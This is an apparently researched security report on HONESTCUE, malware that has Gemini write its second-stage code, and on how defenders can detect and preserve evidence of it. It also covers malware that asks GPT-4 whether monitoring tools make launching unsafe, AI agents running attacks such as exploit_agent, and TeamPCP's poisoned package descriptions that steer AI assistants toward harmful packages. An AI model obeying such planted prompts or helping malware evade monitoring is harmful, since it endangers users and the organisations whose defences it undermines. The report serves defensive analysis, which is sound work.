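The Cork scripts varied before they reached the victim, whereas HONESTCUE's second stage varies after the malware starts. HONESTCUE's second stages are likely to resemble each other more than the Cork scripts did, because its prompts leave little room for different designs and it can't check whether Gemini's code will get past an antivirus product. That similarity helps a scanner that has access to the second-stage code. Each Cork variant was an entirely new file, but HONESTCUE's original file doesn't change,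 so one good signature could catch every copy of a version before Gemini generates any code.

The finding about behaviour applies better to HONESTCUE, because the malware has to contact the API, start the compiler, download the final payload and run it no matter how Gemini writes the code. Windows logs can record most of those steps, much as strace did on Linux.

Unlike the Cork scripts, which all followed the same steps, HONESTCUE's two downloaders differ in how they run the final payload. The temporary-file version saves the payload and starts it as a new process, and logs can record both actions. The in-memory version does neither, and its payload probably runs inside HONESTCUE's own process. To catch both versions, defenders would have to rely on the earlier steps or on what the final payload does.

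Evidence from real samples also favours behavioural detection, although this evidence comes from companies that sell such detection. Arctic Wolf collected 22,331 files that matched its YARA rules for signs of AI between February 2025 and February 2026. About 8% appeared to call a model while running. Signature-based antivirus products detected nothing in 39% of all the files. Arctic Wolf took this as a sign that much of the malware was new, but some of the undetected files may have been harmless. When its analysts ran some of the malware in a laboratory, the samples left traces at several stages of the attack. Unit 42 reported that its endpoint product raised alerts for all 12 of the AI-related samples it encountered on customers' machines.

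Arctic Wolf also found that its own machine-learning scanner blocked most of the laboratory samples before they ran. Such scanners classify files by their overall structure instead of matching known patterns, so new code doesn't automatically defeat static analysis. HONESTCUE's original file would be an interesting test for such a scanner because it has little besides a compiler component and a web connection.

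### Preserving the generated code

An investigator who arrives a week after the attack may find HONESTCUE's file but no trace of the code that Gemini wrote, because the temporary files will be gone and the compiled program disappears from memory when HONESTCUE stops. Running HONESTCUE again would at best produce a new answer from Gemini. Sending Gemini the same prompt many times could show what it usually returns, but the answers wouldn't be evidence of what ran on the victim's machine.

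Several kinds of record could preserve part of the evidence:

| Record | What it can preserve | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Log of new processes | When the compiler ran and which program started it | Contains none of the generated code |
| Log of new files | The names and times of the temporary files | Doesn't save their contents |
| Copies of deleted files | The C# source code and the compiled second stage | Someone must turn this on before the attack |
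| Memory capture | The compiled second stage and perhaps Gemini's reply or the final payload | Works best while HONESTCUE is still running |
| Google's API records | The prompt and perhaps the reply | Google controls them and may not keep them for long |

Copies of deleted files would be the most useful, because they could include the source code exactly as Gemini wrote it. Sysmon has an option to save them, and some commercial security products can do something similar. Saving every deleted file would quickly fill a disk, so a company would probably save only source code and programs in temporary folders.

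A memory capture is a copy of everything in a computer's working memory at one moment. If it is taken while HONESTCUE is running, it should include the second stage, because the .NET Framework normally keeps a loaded program in memory until the whole process ends. An analyst can turn the compiled program back into readable C#, but without Gemini's comments and some of its variable names. The text of Gemini's reply is less likely to survive, since Windows may reuse that memory within seconds. Restarting the computer, as many people first do when they suspect an infection, destroys all of this evidence.

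Losing the final payload is worse than losing the second stage, because investigators can still read the second stage's purpose in the prompt. The prompt contains no information about the final payload, which determines whether the attacker stole passwords, encrypted files or did nothing at all. If the in-memory downloader fetched the payload and the attacker has since removed it from Discord, a memory capture might contain the only remaining copy.

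## What can defenders see on the network?

On the network, HONESTCUE looks like a program that uses Gemini and then downloads a file, in some cases from Discord. Plenty of harmless software does one or the other. The most useful clue is which program made the connections, which defenders usually have to get from the machine's logs.

### Why the traffic looks ordinary

Much traditional network detection relies on lists of servers that attackers have used before. HONESTCUE connects first to Google, which companies can't block without disrupting their own work. It also downloads a file from Discord's delivery network, which carries the pictures and game files that Discord users share, so the connection reveals little about what the file is.

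HONESTCUE normally uses TLS, the encryption behind "https" web addresses, both to contact Gemini and to download its final payload. Equipment between the victim and Google therefore can't read the prompt or the C# code that Gemini returns. A network scanner can't check the final payload for malware either, unless it decrypts the traffic first.

A connection to an AI service from a program other than a browser might once have been unusual enough to investigate, but such connections are now much more common. Canzanese (2026), in *Beyond Shadow AI*, reports that 75% of organisations use Claude Code and 58% use Codex, two coding tools that contact AI services without a browser. A year earlier the share was negligible. The figures come from the security company Netskope and cover a subset of its customers, according to SecurityBrief Asia. An organisation presumably counts as a user even if only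 a few of its programmers have the tool, so such connections may still be rare on most office computers.

### What remains visible without decryption

Before a program connects to Gemini, the computer looks up the service's name in DNS, the system that translates names into numerical addresses. A company that runs its own DNS server can log this lookup. The name usually appears again, unencrypted, at the start of the TLS connection. Network equipment can also record the time, the server's address and the amount of data sent each way.

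*TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, March 2026) is a standard for encrypting the site's name at the start of the connection. When it is used, an observer can tell which provider the computer is contacting, but not which of the provider's sites. The program and the server must both support the standard, and the DNS lookup may still reveal the name.

Traffic volume is little help in detecting HONESTCUE, because a prompt of a few sentences and a short program in reply would look like any small API request. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reviews studies that used the size and timing of packets in encrypted AI traffic to infer the topic of a conversation or identify the software involved. These methods need special equipment and trained models, and they give only a probability. Some also depend on replies that arrive a few words at a time, but HONESTCUE's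 author had no reason to request code that way, since the malware needs the whole program before it can compile it.

Network equipment also can't identify which program opened a connection. If an employee's approved AI assistant and HONESTCUE run on the same computer, both appear as that computer contacting Google. Sysmon, the monitoring tool that can record the compiler starting, can also record each DNS lookup and the program that made it.

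### What decryption adds

Some companies route their traffic through a proxy, a server that decrypts each connection, inspects it and encrypts it again before passing it on. They install their own certificate on their computers so that programs accept the proxy in place of the real server. HONESTCUE would probably accept the proxy too, since Windows programs normally trust the certificates Windows trusts.

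The proxy could then scan the final payload before it reached the victim. It could also compare the prompt with the prompts Google Threat Intelligence Group published, and check whether the API key belongs to the company. An unfamiliar key would be a good reason to investigate, though it might be an employee's personal key. If the proxy stored Gemini's reply, investigators would have the exact C# code even after Windows had deleted the temporary files.

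But a proxy that reads everything also reads employees' passwords and private messages, and some programs don't work through one. The law may limit monitoring too. In France, according to Canale and Soulis, employers must tell staff about it beforehand, and those with at least 50 employees must first consult the works council.

An AI gateway is a server that receives AI requests from a company's approved programs, adds the API key, forwards them to the provider and logs the prompts. HONESTCUE's prompts would not appear in that log, because the malware has its own key and contacts Google directly. But once every approved program uses the gateway, any direct connection to Gemini's API is suspicious, and the company can block such connections without interrupting approved work.

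### Two attacks that used AI traffic as cover

Attackers have also used AI services, or imitations of them, to send orders to infected machines.

Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a backdoor that the company's incident responders discovered in July 2025, in a network where the attackers had been present for several months. SesameOp used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom AI assistants, as a place to leave messages:

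1. The attacker stored an encrypted command in an OpenAI account.
2. The backdoor logged in to the account with an API key, fetched the command and deleted it from the account.
3. It decrypted the command and ran it on the victim's machine.
4. It encrypted the result and posted it to the same account for the attacker to collect.

None of this used a model. OpenAI found that the account had made only limited API calls and had not otherwise used its models or services. OpenAI disabled the account and its key, and Google can do much the same with the account and key that HONESTCUE uses.

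The malware that Akamai found connected to the attackers' own server on Tencent Cloud, a Chinese cloud service, rather than to an AI company. The attackers had given the server's address the same ending as that of a widely copied OpenAI service for chat requests. They could use the server to run commands, steal files and take screenshots.

A real chat request of this kind names a model, contains the conversation so far and carries an API key. The malware's requests contained only a string of encoded text. Akamai compared them with traffic to 151 such addresses among its customers and found that the real requests all had a similar structure. It acknowledged that the attackers could have put a model behind their server but thought the address was camouflage.

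The camouflage is a little odd because it is in the ending of the web address, which TLS encrypts. On an encrypted connection, only someone who had decrypted the traffic would see it, and that person could also see that the request was malformed.

| | HONESTCUE | SesameOp | Akamai's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it connects | Gemini's API, then the payload's host | OpenAI's Assistants API | The attackers' server on Tencent Cloud |
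| What it sends | A prompt in plain English | Encrypted results | Encoded data about the victim |
| What it receives | C# source code | Encrypted commands | Encoded commands |
| What a model does | Writes the second stage | Nothing | Probably nothing |

Neither SesameOp nor the Akamai case is evidence that attackers use models as HONESTCUE does. The two cases also call for different defences. A list of AI companies' addresses would include the destinations of HONESTCUE and SesameOp, but not the Tencent server in the Akamai case. Akamai recommends checking AI requests for missing or malformed fields, which would detect the traffic in its own case. HONESTCUE would pass that check because it sends Gemini a genuine request.

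### Blocking and allow-listing

A company that doesn't use Gemini's API can block it. Employees could probably keep using the Gemini chat site, which has a separate address. Blocking Discord as well would disrupt a bank very little but a games company more, and the attacker could get around that block by hosting the payload elsewhere in the next version.

Blocking all AI services is more disruptive. Canale and Soulis argue that it drives employees to personal devices, where the company sees even less, and they cite a modelling study in which bans left the risk about as high as before. But HONESTCUE can't switch to a personal device to get around a block, so a block would work better against the malware than against employees who want to use AI.

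Companies can also allow only approved accounts. Google Cloud's *Configure organization restrictions* explains how a proxy can add a list of permitted organisations to each request, so that Google refuses access to anyone else's resources. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to do this. The strictest setting can break ordinary websites that keep their images in Google's cloud storage, but a looser one avoids this.

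Enforcing approved accounts would probably not stop HONESTCUE, because the malware very likely uses the Gemini API that developers reach with a simple key. Google Cloud's *Supported services* lists Vertex AI, through which businesses can use Gemini, but not this separate API. Enforcement would also affect many employees, since Gomez (2026), in *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks*, reports that nearly half of workplace AI conversations take place in personal accounts.

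Allowing only approved programs to contact AI services should work better, because HONESTCUE is a separate program that no company would approve. But someone has to update the list as new tools appear. Malware can also hide inside an approved program, as SesameOp's attackers did by loading malicious code into Microsoft's Visual Studio tools.

### Alerting on unusual programs

A company that doesn't want to block anything can have its security software raise an alert when an unexpected program contacts an AI service. A set of detections for PROMPTFLUX shows how much the details of such rules matter.

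*PromptFlux*, from the log-search software company Splunk, combines three rules. They flag new files in the Windows Startup folder, DNS lookups of AI services, and programs or scripts created in temporary folders. Splunk classes all three as "Anomaly", meaning a match is unusual but doesn't prove an attack.

The DNS rule, at least in its first version, would miss both HONESTCUE and PROMPTFLUX. Splunk's *Windows AI Platform DNS Query* matches only lookups of one Hugging Face address by five named programs, including Python and PowerShell. Both malware families contact Gemini instead, and PROMPTFLUX is also a VBScript file, which Windows normally runs with a program that isn't among the five. The rule seems to have come from work on PROMPTSTEAL, which used Hugging Face. Splunk's *Hugging Face* shows that the company tested the rule on data from that malware. The Startup folder rule suits PROMPTFLUX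 much better, because the malware was meant to save new copies of itself there.

Elastic's *Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints* (2025) is a broader rule that covers more than 100 addresses, including Gemini's API. It flags DNS lookups of these addresses by scripting tools, or by programs that lack a trusted signature and run from places such as a user's own folders. It should catch PROMPTFLUX. It should also catch HONESTCUE if the file is unsigned and runs from a location such as the Downloads folder, but Google did not publish whether the file is signed or where it runs.

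Elastic labels the rule "Noise: High" and reduces the noise by exempting browsers, software from several trusted companies, and everything in the Program Files folders. That last exemption might have kept the rule from detecting SesameOp, since Visual Studio normally installs its tools in those folders.

Microsoft published a search that groups connections to OpenAI's API by program and counts how many machines and days each program ran on. Defenders could adapt it to HONESTCUE by replacing OpenAI's address with Gemini's. A program on 300 machines is probably something the company installed, whereas one on a single machine is worth investigating. The search identifies programs by file name, so it would count malware with a common program's name as that program.

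### Combining two signs

Canale and Soulis tested rules that combine a connection's destination with the program's behaviour. They were looking for unapproved AI agents (programs that let a model choose actions on a computer), not malware. They also tested two rules that ignored the destination. One flagged any program that had a secure web connection and ran commands, and the other did the same only for scripting tools and similar software. Each flagged four of nine harmless workloads, including the routine installation of a JavaScript package.

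The researchers' own detector also checked whether the connection went to a known AI service or a local model. It flagged none of the nine and found all 12 test agents in most runs. The comparison makes the detector look better than it is, because the researchers had corrected it after seeing some of the same tests. The detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds and exited before the scan. HONESTCUE's exchange with Gemini may be just as brief, so defenders would need continuous logs to catch it.

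For HONESTCUE, the natural second sign is the C# compiler starting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 of a company's machines legitimately contact an AI service from a program other than a browser, and one more does so because it is infected with HONESTCUE. Alerting on that contact alone would produce 401 alerts, 400 of them false. If 1% of the 400 legitimate machines also start the C# compiler, requiring both signs would cut the false alerts to four and keep the true one.

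More generally, if a share $q$ of the 400 machines also start the compiler, the proportion of alerts that are true is

$$\frac{1}{1+400q}.$$

With $q = 0.01$, 20% of the alerts are true, compared with about 0.25% for the first sign alone. But people who use AI outside a browser are often programmers, who are also the most likely to compile C#. If $q$ were 0.1, the company would have 41 alerts, only about 2% of them true. Requiring the same program to contact the AI service and start the compiler should remove many of the false alerts.

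The example also assumes that HONESTCUE reaches Gemini, receives a reply and passes it to the compiler, and that the infected machine's logs record both the contact with Gemini and the start of the compiler. If Google had already revoked the key, the malware would probably contact Gemini but never start the compiler, so the stricter rule would miss it. The second stage wouldn't run, but HONESTCUE would still be on the machine.

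## How much of a threat has AI-querying malware been so far?

AI-querying malware has done little documented damage. Investigators have tied two families to real attacks: PROMPTSTEAL in Ukraine and QUIETVAULT in the Nx compromise, where QUIETVAULT's conventional code stole most of the secrets. The best-known attempt to count AI malware on real machines found none that was known to query a model, but its data end too early to show much about HONESTCUE. In 2026, attackers seem to have gained more from running AI agents themselves than from putting model calls inside malware.

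### Unit 42's search for 405 samples

In August 2026, Unit 42 searched records from customers of its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, for the hashes of the 405 samples in its AI malware collection. Twelve had appeared on machines protected by the company's Cortex XDR product, in organisations across three countries. All 12 triggered alerts, and none required a new method of detection. Separate records of files sent for sandbox analysis contained about 15 to 20 of the samples.

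Unit 42 concluded that about 97% of the samples existed only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal. Proof-of-concept code made up the largest group. Many of these programs attacked only the computer they ran on or addresses on a private network, and kept detailed debugging logs that a working criminal would turn off. Some ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover the money. A second group came from companies that were testing their own defences and tended to upload the same file several times in a short period, often during office hours. The rest were conventional malware with AI branding.

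HONESTCUE would probably count as proof-of-concept code, although its upload history differs from that of Unit 42's research samples. Those were typically uploaded once, by a university or security organisation, whereas one submitter seems to have uploaded a series of HONESTCUE drafts.

The samples that reached customers belonged to five families:

| Family | What it is | Its connection with AI |
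|---|---|---|
| FunkSec | Ransomware | A model probably wrote part of the code |
| Recipe Lister | A backdoor inside a fake recipe app | It posed as an AI application |
| Oyster | A backdoor inside a fake Dropbox installer | Unit 42 links it to AI-written delivery code |
| Rhadamanthys | An information stealer | It arrived through a chain of malware made with AI |
| An unnamed component | Malware posing as part of the antivirus product 360 Total Security | It arrived alongside AI-branded lures |

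Unit 42 did not describe any of the five pieces of malware as querying a model while running, the way HONESTCUE does. Unit 42's conclusion that the AI component does not evade detection is therefore based on malware that used AI, if at all, only before it reached the victim.

Recipe Lister was by far the most widespread, reaching more than 50 organisations and triggering over 9,600 alerts. Static detection initially missed it because its installer had a valid digital signature. The security software later flagged it because few machines in an organisation had files from that signer and the file's contents looked packed or encrypted. These signals made up for the static detection failure, but they had nothing to do with calling a model.

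### Why the 3% figure says little about HONESTCUE

The endpoint records Unit 42 published run from December 2024 to June 2025, so they were more than a year old at publication. They end before Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) first saw HONESTCUE, in September 2025. QUIETVAULT and PROMPTLOCK appeared in August 2025 and PROMPTSPY in 2026. Of the AI-querying families GTIG has named, only PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL were known by June 2025, and GTIG had just found them.

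A sample that nobody had written by June 2025 could not appear in those records. If a share $s$ of the 405 samples was newer than that, the proportion of the remaining samples that reached a customer is

$$\frac{12}{405(1-s)}.$$

With $s = 0.5$, an invented value, the result is about 6% instead of 3%. Unit 42 did not publish the ages of its samples, so nobody outside the company can make the correction.

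Searching by hash also misses other versions of the same program, which matters for malware that changes as often as HONESTCUE did.

The records also cover only Palo Alto Networks' customers. APT28 sent PROMPTSTEAL to Ukrainian government bodies, and many of QUIETVAULT's victims were individual software developers. These victims may not use the company's Cortex XDR software, so a sample missing from the records may still have been used in attacks, not just uploaded to VirusTotal.

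The perfect detection score is less impressive than it sounds, too. If a product misses a share $m$ of samples like these, its chance of detecting all $n$ of them is

$$(1-m)^n,$$

assuming that each detection is independent. With 12 samples, a product that misses 22% would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. The samples weren't independent, because most of them were versions of FunkSec. (Unit 42's text counts seven versions, but its list of hashes has eight, which is the number needed to reach 12.) If each family counts once, the same calculation allows a miss rate of about 45%.

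The upload histories are good evidence that most publicly available AI malware consists of experiments, tests and branding, but they can't show how often malware like HONESTCUE would get past security software.

### Two programs that asked a model for advice

Another Unit 42 article, *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware*, examines two cases in which the malware did query a model. Unit 42 found both in public sources, not on customers' machines.

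One information stealer prompts GPT-3.5 Turbo for the number of milliseconds to pause. It also requests a way to disguise its communications, but only logs the answer and never applies it. It then requests a short, professional-sounding message to make the transfer of stolen data look legitimate. The malware sends this message with the data, along with the label "LLM-enhanced", which would give defenders an excellent signature for detecting it.

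Unit 42 called the stealer's AI features "AI theater", although the stealer's log lists them as "100% operational". The stealing code does work, but by default it sends the data to an address on the same computer, which suggests that the author was still testing it.

The other program is a dropper for Sliver, an open-source tool for simulating attacks. It first collects information about the computer, including running programs, security software, network connections and time since the last restart. It then sends this to GPT-4 and prompts it to assess whether launching Sliver would be safe. The model returns a yes or no, a confidence score and a reason. If the answer is no, the dropper waits and repeats the query.

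Unit 42 published a log in which GPT-4 answered no both times it was asked whether to launch. In the first case, the dropper had apparently failed to collect a list of running programs, and GPT-4 replied that it didn't have enough information. In the second, GPT-4 advised against launching because Sysmon, Microsoft's monitoring tool, was running.

Unlike the stealer's requests, this one affects what the malware does. Droppers usually make the same check against a fixed list of programs to avoid, and analysts can read that list. Unit 42 pointed out that asking a model instead could keep defenders from learning exactly what the malware is hiding from. HONESTCUE's author gets a similar benefit by leaving the downloading code out of the file.

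The dropper has to send a detailed inventory of the victim's machine to OpenAI, which can revoke the dropper's access. Its prompt also describes in plain English the kinds of risk its author was worried about. A fixed list would work offline and give the same answer every time, so the model's judgement would have to be considerably better than the list's to justify using it.

Unit 42 divides malware authors' uses of AI into writing malware, making decisions with a remote model, and making decisions with a model on the victim's machine. It knew of no real attacks of the last kind. HONESTCUE falls between the first two because a remote model writes code during the attack but makes no decisions about the attack itself.

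### The critics of Google's November 2025 report

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations" and called this a new phase of AI abuse. It named PROMPTFLUX, PROMPTSTEAL, QUIETVAULT, PROMPTLOCK and FRUITSHELL.

Dan Goodin of Ars Technica replied that all five were easy to detect, even with products that rely on static signatures, and gave defenders no reason to adopt new defences. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, told Goodin that the five showed how slowly this kind of malware was developing. Both objected that weak or unfinished programs did not amount to a new phase, though neither claimed that AI was useless to attackers.

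Google's own report contained much of the evidence for this. Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* noted that two of the five pieces of malware, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTLOCK, were considered experimental. The full report included this detail, but someone who read only the opening might have expected all five to be ready for use in attacks.

According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, researchers at the New York University engineering school built PROMPTLOCK as an experiment, and ESET initially mistook it for an active threat. NYU Tandon then cited Google's report as confirmation that attackers were making similar malware, although one of the report's five examples was PROMPTLOCK itself.

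The critics' point about detection is harder to assess. Companies can easily detect a file once another company has published its hash, but detecting it before anyone knows to look is much harder. MalTerminal, which uses GPT-4 to generate ransomware or a reverse shell, seems to have gone unrecognised for about two years. That may be because nobody used it against a victim, so it is only modest evidence that such malware can evade detection.

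PROMPTSTEAL is Google's strongest counterexample to critics who describe this malware as experimental. A Russian government-backed group used it against Ukraine, so at least one capable attacker thought querying a model was worthwhile in a real operation, even though the commands it requested were simple. QUIETVAULT was also used in real attacks, although its AI step performed poorly.

In February 2026, the introduction to the Google Threat Intelligence Group report that described HONESTCUE used the more modest phrase "early indicators and offensive proofs of concept". The phrase is a fair description of HONESTCUE, but it is difficult to prove wrong, because malware can be called an early indicator for years even if nothing follows it.

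The critics were largely right about what the programs could do in 2025, and Google was right that some attackers had begun using them. The two sides disagreed mostly about how much a few cases mattered.

### Old failures and newer models

Some of the weaknesses that critics noticed came from the models of the time. The stealer that Unit 42 examined used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the Sliver dropper used GPT-4, and PROMPTFLUX used Gemini 1.5 Flash, none of which was a leading model by late 2025. Wiz found that generated code seemed to fail in several early cases, but that result reflects the models and prompts used and doesn't show what a model could do a year later.

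By November 2026, attackers had a system that could do a far harder job than writing HONESTCUE's second stage. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system of several AI agents that Google's researchers named exploit_agent. It compares versions of widely used software to find what a security patch changed, works out the weakness that the patch fixes, and writes and runs an exploit (code that takes advantage of the weakness).

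A model that can write a working exploit from a patch should easily write a short C# downloader, especially when the prompt names the functions to use. If HONESTCUE called a current model, its code would very probably compile much more reliably than code from the models used in the early failures. The malware would still need a valid key, access to the API and a model that does not refuse the request.

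Better models haven't made all generated code dependable. On 21 October 2026, developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Otto reports that most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. This is compatible with exploit_agent's success, because an agent can test its code, while anyone can publish a model's first attempt without testing it.

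That difference matters for HONESTCUE. Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of writing working code for some difficult task. A program that asks once will usually fail. An agent that makes ten independent attempts and recognises a successful one has a

$$1-(1-0.3)^{10} \approx 97\%$$

chance of succeeding. In practice, the agent can also use the error from one attempt to improve the next, so its attempts aren't independent. HONESTCUE, as Google described it, has no way of sending a compiler error back to Gemini.

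### From model calls to agents

An agent is a program that gives a model a goal and access to tools, then repeatedly lets the model choose the next step. According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, attackers had mostly asked models for code or advice and used the answers themselves. With an agent, they can hand over several stages of an attack at once.

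*From Prompting to Autonomy*, Google Threat Intelligence Group's 8 September report, is about this change. It covers activity from the second quarter of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials in under six*. In its main case, a financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud account, then combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions for the agents. In less than six hours, this system planned, built and carried out a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials from other organisations.

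The agents ran the scans, fixed errors as they occurred and switched between internet addresses without waiting for a person. Their traffic came from the victim's legitimate cloud addresses, which made it harder to recognise. CyberInsider reports that GTIG considered the agents' speed and independence significant, since the hacking techniques were not new.

For comparison, Wiz found fewer than 100 different working secrets in the files in its sample that QUIETVAULT's AI step had stolen. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the thousands reported in the six-hour campaign may include credentials that no longer worked. Even so, the agents appear to have contributed much more to that attack than the assistants did to QUIETVAULT's.

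GTIG also found a server running a system called Recon, whose dashboard could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets. A Chinese espionage group tried to build a framework for an agent that could observe a target and choose how to explore it, but CyberInsider reports that the group got no further than the attempt.

Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some*. That claim is broad enough to include someone who used a chatbot to correct the grammar in a phishing email. The six-hour campaign is better evidence of a change in what attackers can do.

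On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave defenders advice on attackers who use penetration-testing agent systems such as ARTEX. Like Sliver, these tools can be useful to both hired testers and criminals.

Google Threat Intelligence Group published another report on 16 November, describing the exploit_agent case. Google's analysts believe this attack was the first that AI ran from beginning to end without a person involved. They think the operators spoke Russian, because the code contained comments in Russian, but they did not name a group or a government. Stolen data on one of the attackers' servers indicated that the targets included French media, entertainment and education websites.

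In September, GTIG wrote that it had not seen attackers use a fully automated system to discover and exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. The November case doesn't simply contradict that, because exploit_agent, as Otto describes it, learns about flaws from developers' fixes, so the developers usually know about them already. It is still very useful to an attacker, because many organisations take days or weeks to install a patch.

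Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from about 11 a month earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. The increase is consistent with AI speeding up the search for flaws, but a count alone can't show how attackers found them.

Google has a commercial interest here, as it did with HONESTCUE. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), a short post that accompanied the November report, also promotes a Google security product that uses Gemini. Still, the report gives much more evidence that exploit_agent has been used, including data from victims, than Google has published for HONESTCUE.

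### How an agent differs from a model call inside malware

HONESTCUE and exploit_agent both use a model to write code that nobody reviews before it runs. They differ in where the model's work happens and what it can respond to:

| | HONESTCUE | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI requests start | The victim's machine | The attackers' side |
| What the model works from | A fixed prompt | A goal, tools and information about the software |
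| Who chooses the steps | The malware's author, in advance | The agents, during the attack |
| Where the API key is | Very probably in the malware file | In a settings file that the attacker can edit |
| What reaches the victim | A program containing a prompt | Exploits and conventional tools such as web shells |

A web shell is a small program that an attacker installs on a web server to run commands there. A company that finds one may not find a prompt, an API key or any connection to an AI service, because the agent ran elsewhere. Searching files for keys and prompts would detect HONESTCUE but not the web shell.

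Providers also have less control over exploit_agent than over HONESTCUE. exploit_agent uses both leading companies' models and models that the attackers host themselves. If a provider revoked a key, the attackers could put a new one in the settings file or rely on their own models. If HONESTCUE's key were revoked, its author would have to replace it in every copy of the malware.

According to Otto, the agents give up stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces as they work. HONESTCUE's author made nearly the opposite choice, accepting extra ways for the malware to fail in order to hide a small piece of code. Criminals who want to attack many organisations before those organisations install a patch may not care much about leaving such traces, but a spy who wants to stay in one network for a year would.

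PROMPTSPY comes closest to combining the two approaches. The malware itself calls Gemini, and it sends Gemini the result of each tap before getting the next one, which makes it more adaptable than HONESTCUE.

### Has HONESTCUE appeared again?

Google's May 2026 report mentioned HONESTCUE only in a review of earlier findings and announced no new samples. CyberInsider's and ITPro's accounts of the September report don't mention it, nor does Otto's account of the November report. This lack of news fits GTIG's view of the malware as a proof of concept, but it is weak evidence that its developer stopped working on it, because HONESTCUE was a small item even in February, when several news articles omitted it.

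The author may have had less reason to continue. An attacker can now have an AI agent write a downloader, test it against antivirus products and fix the errors before anything reaches a victim. The finished program would need no API key and would not depend on Gemini returning working code. Better agents have therefore strengthened Wiz's objection that attackers could generate and test the code beforehand.

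Some malware still contains prompts, however. ITPro reports that TeamPCP, the group that compromised LiteLLM, used malware containing malicious prompts to run commands without the victim noticing. The group also altered the descriptions of open-source packages so that AI assistants would recommend harmful ones to programmers. Like QUIETVAULT, these attacks exploit AI tools the victim already uses, so the attacker doesn't have to supply or pay for a model.
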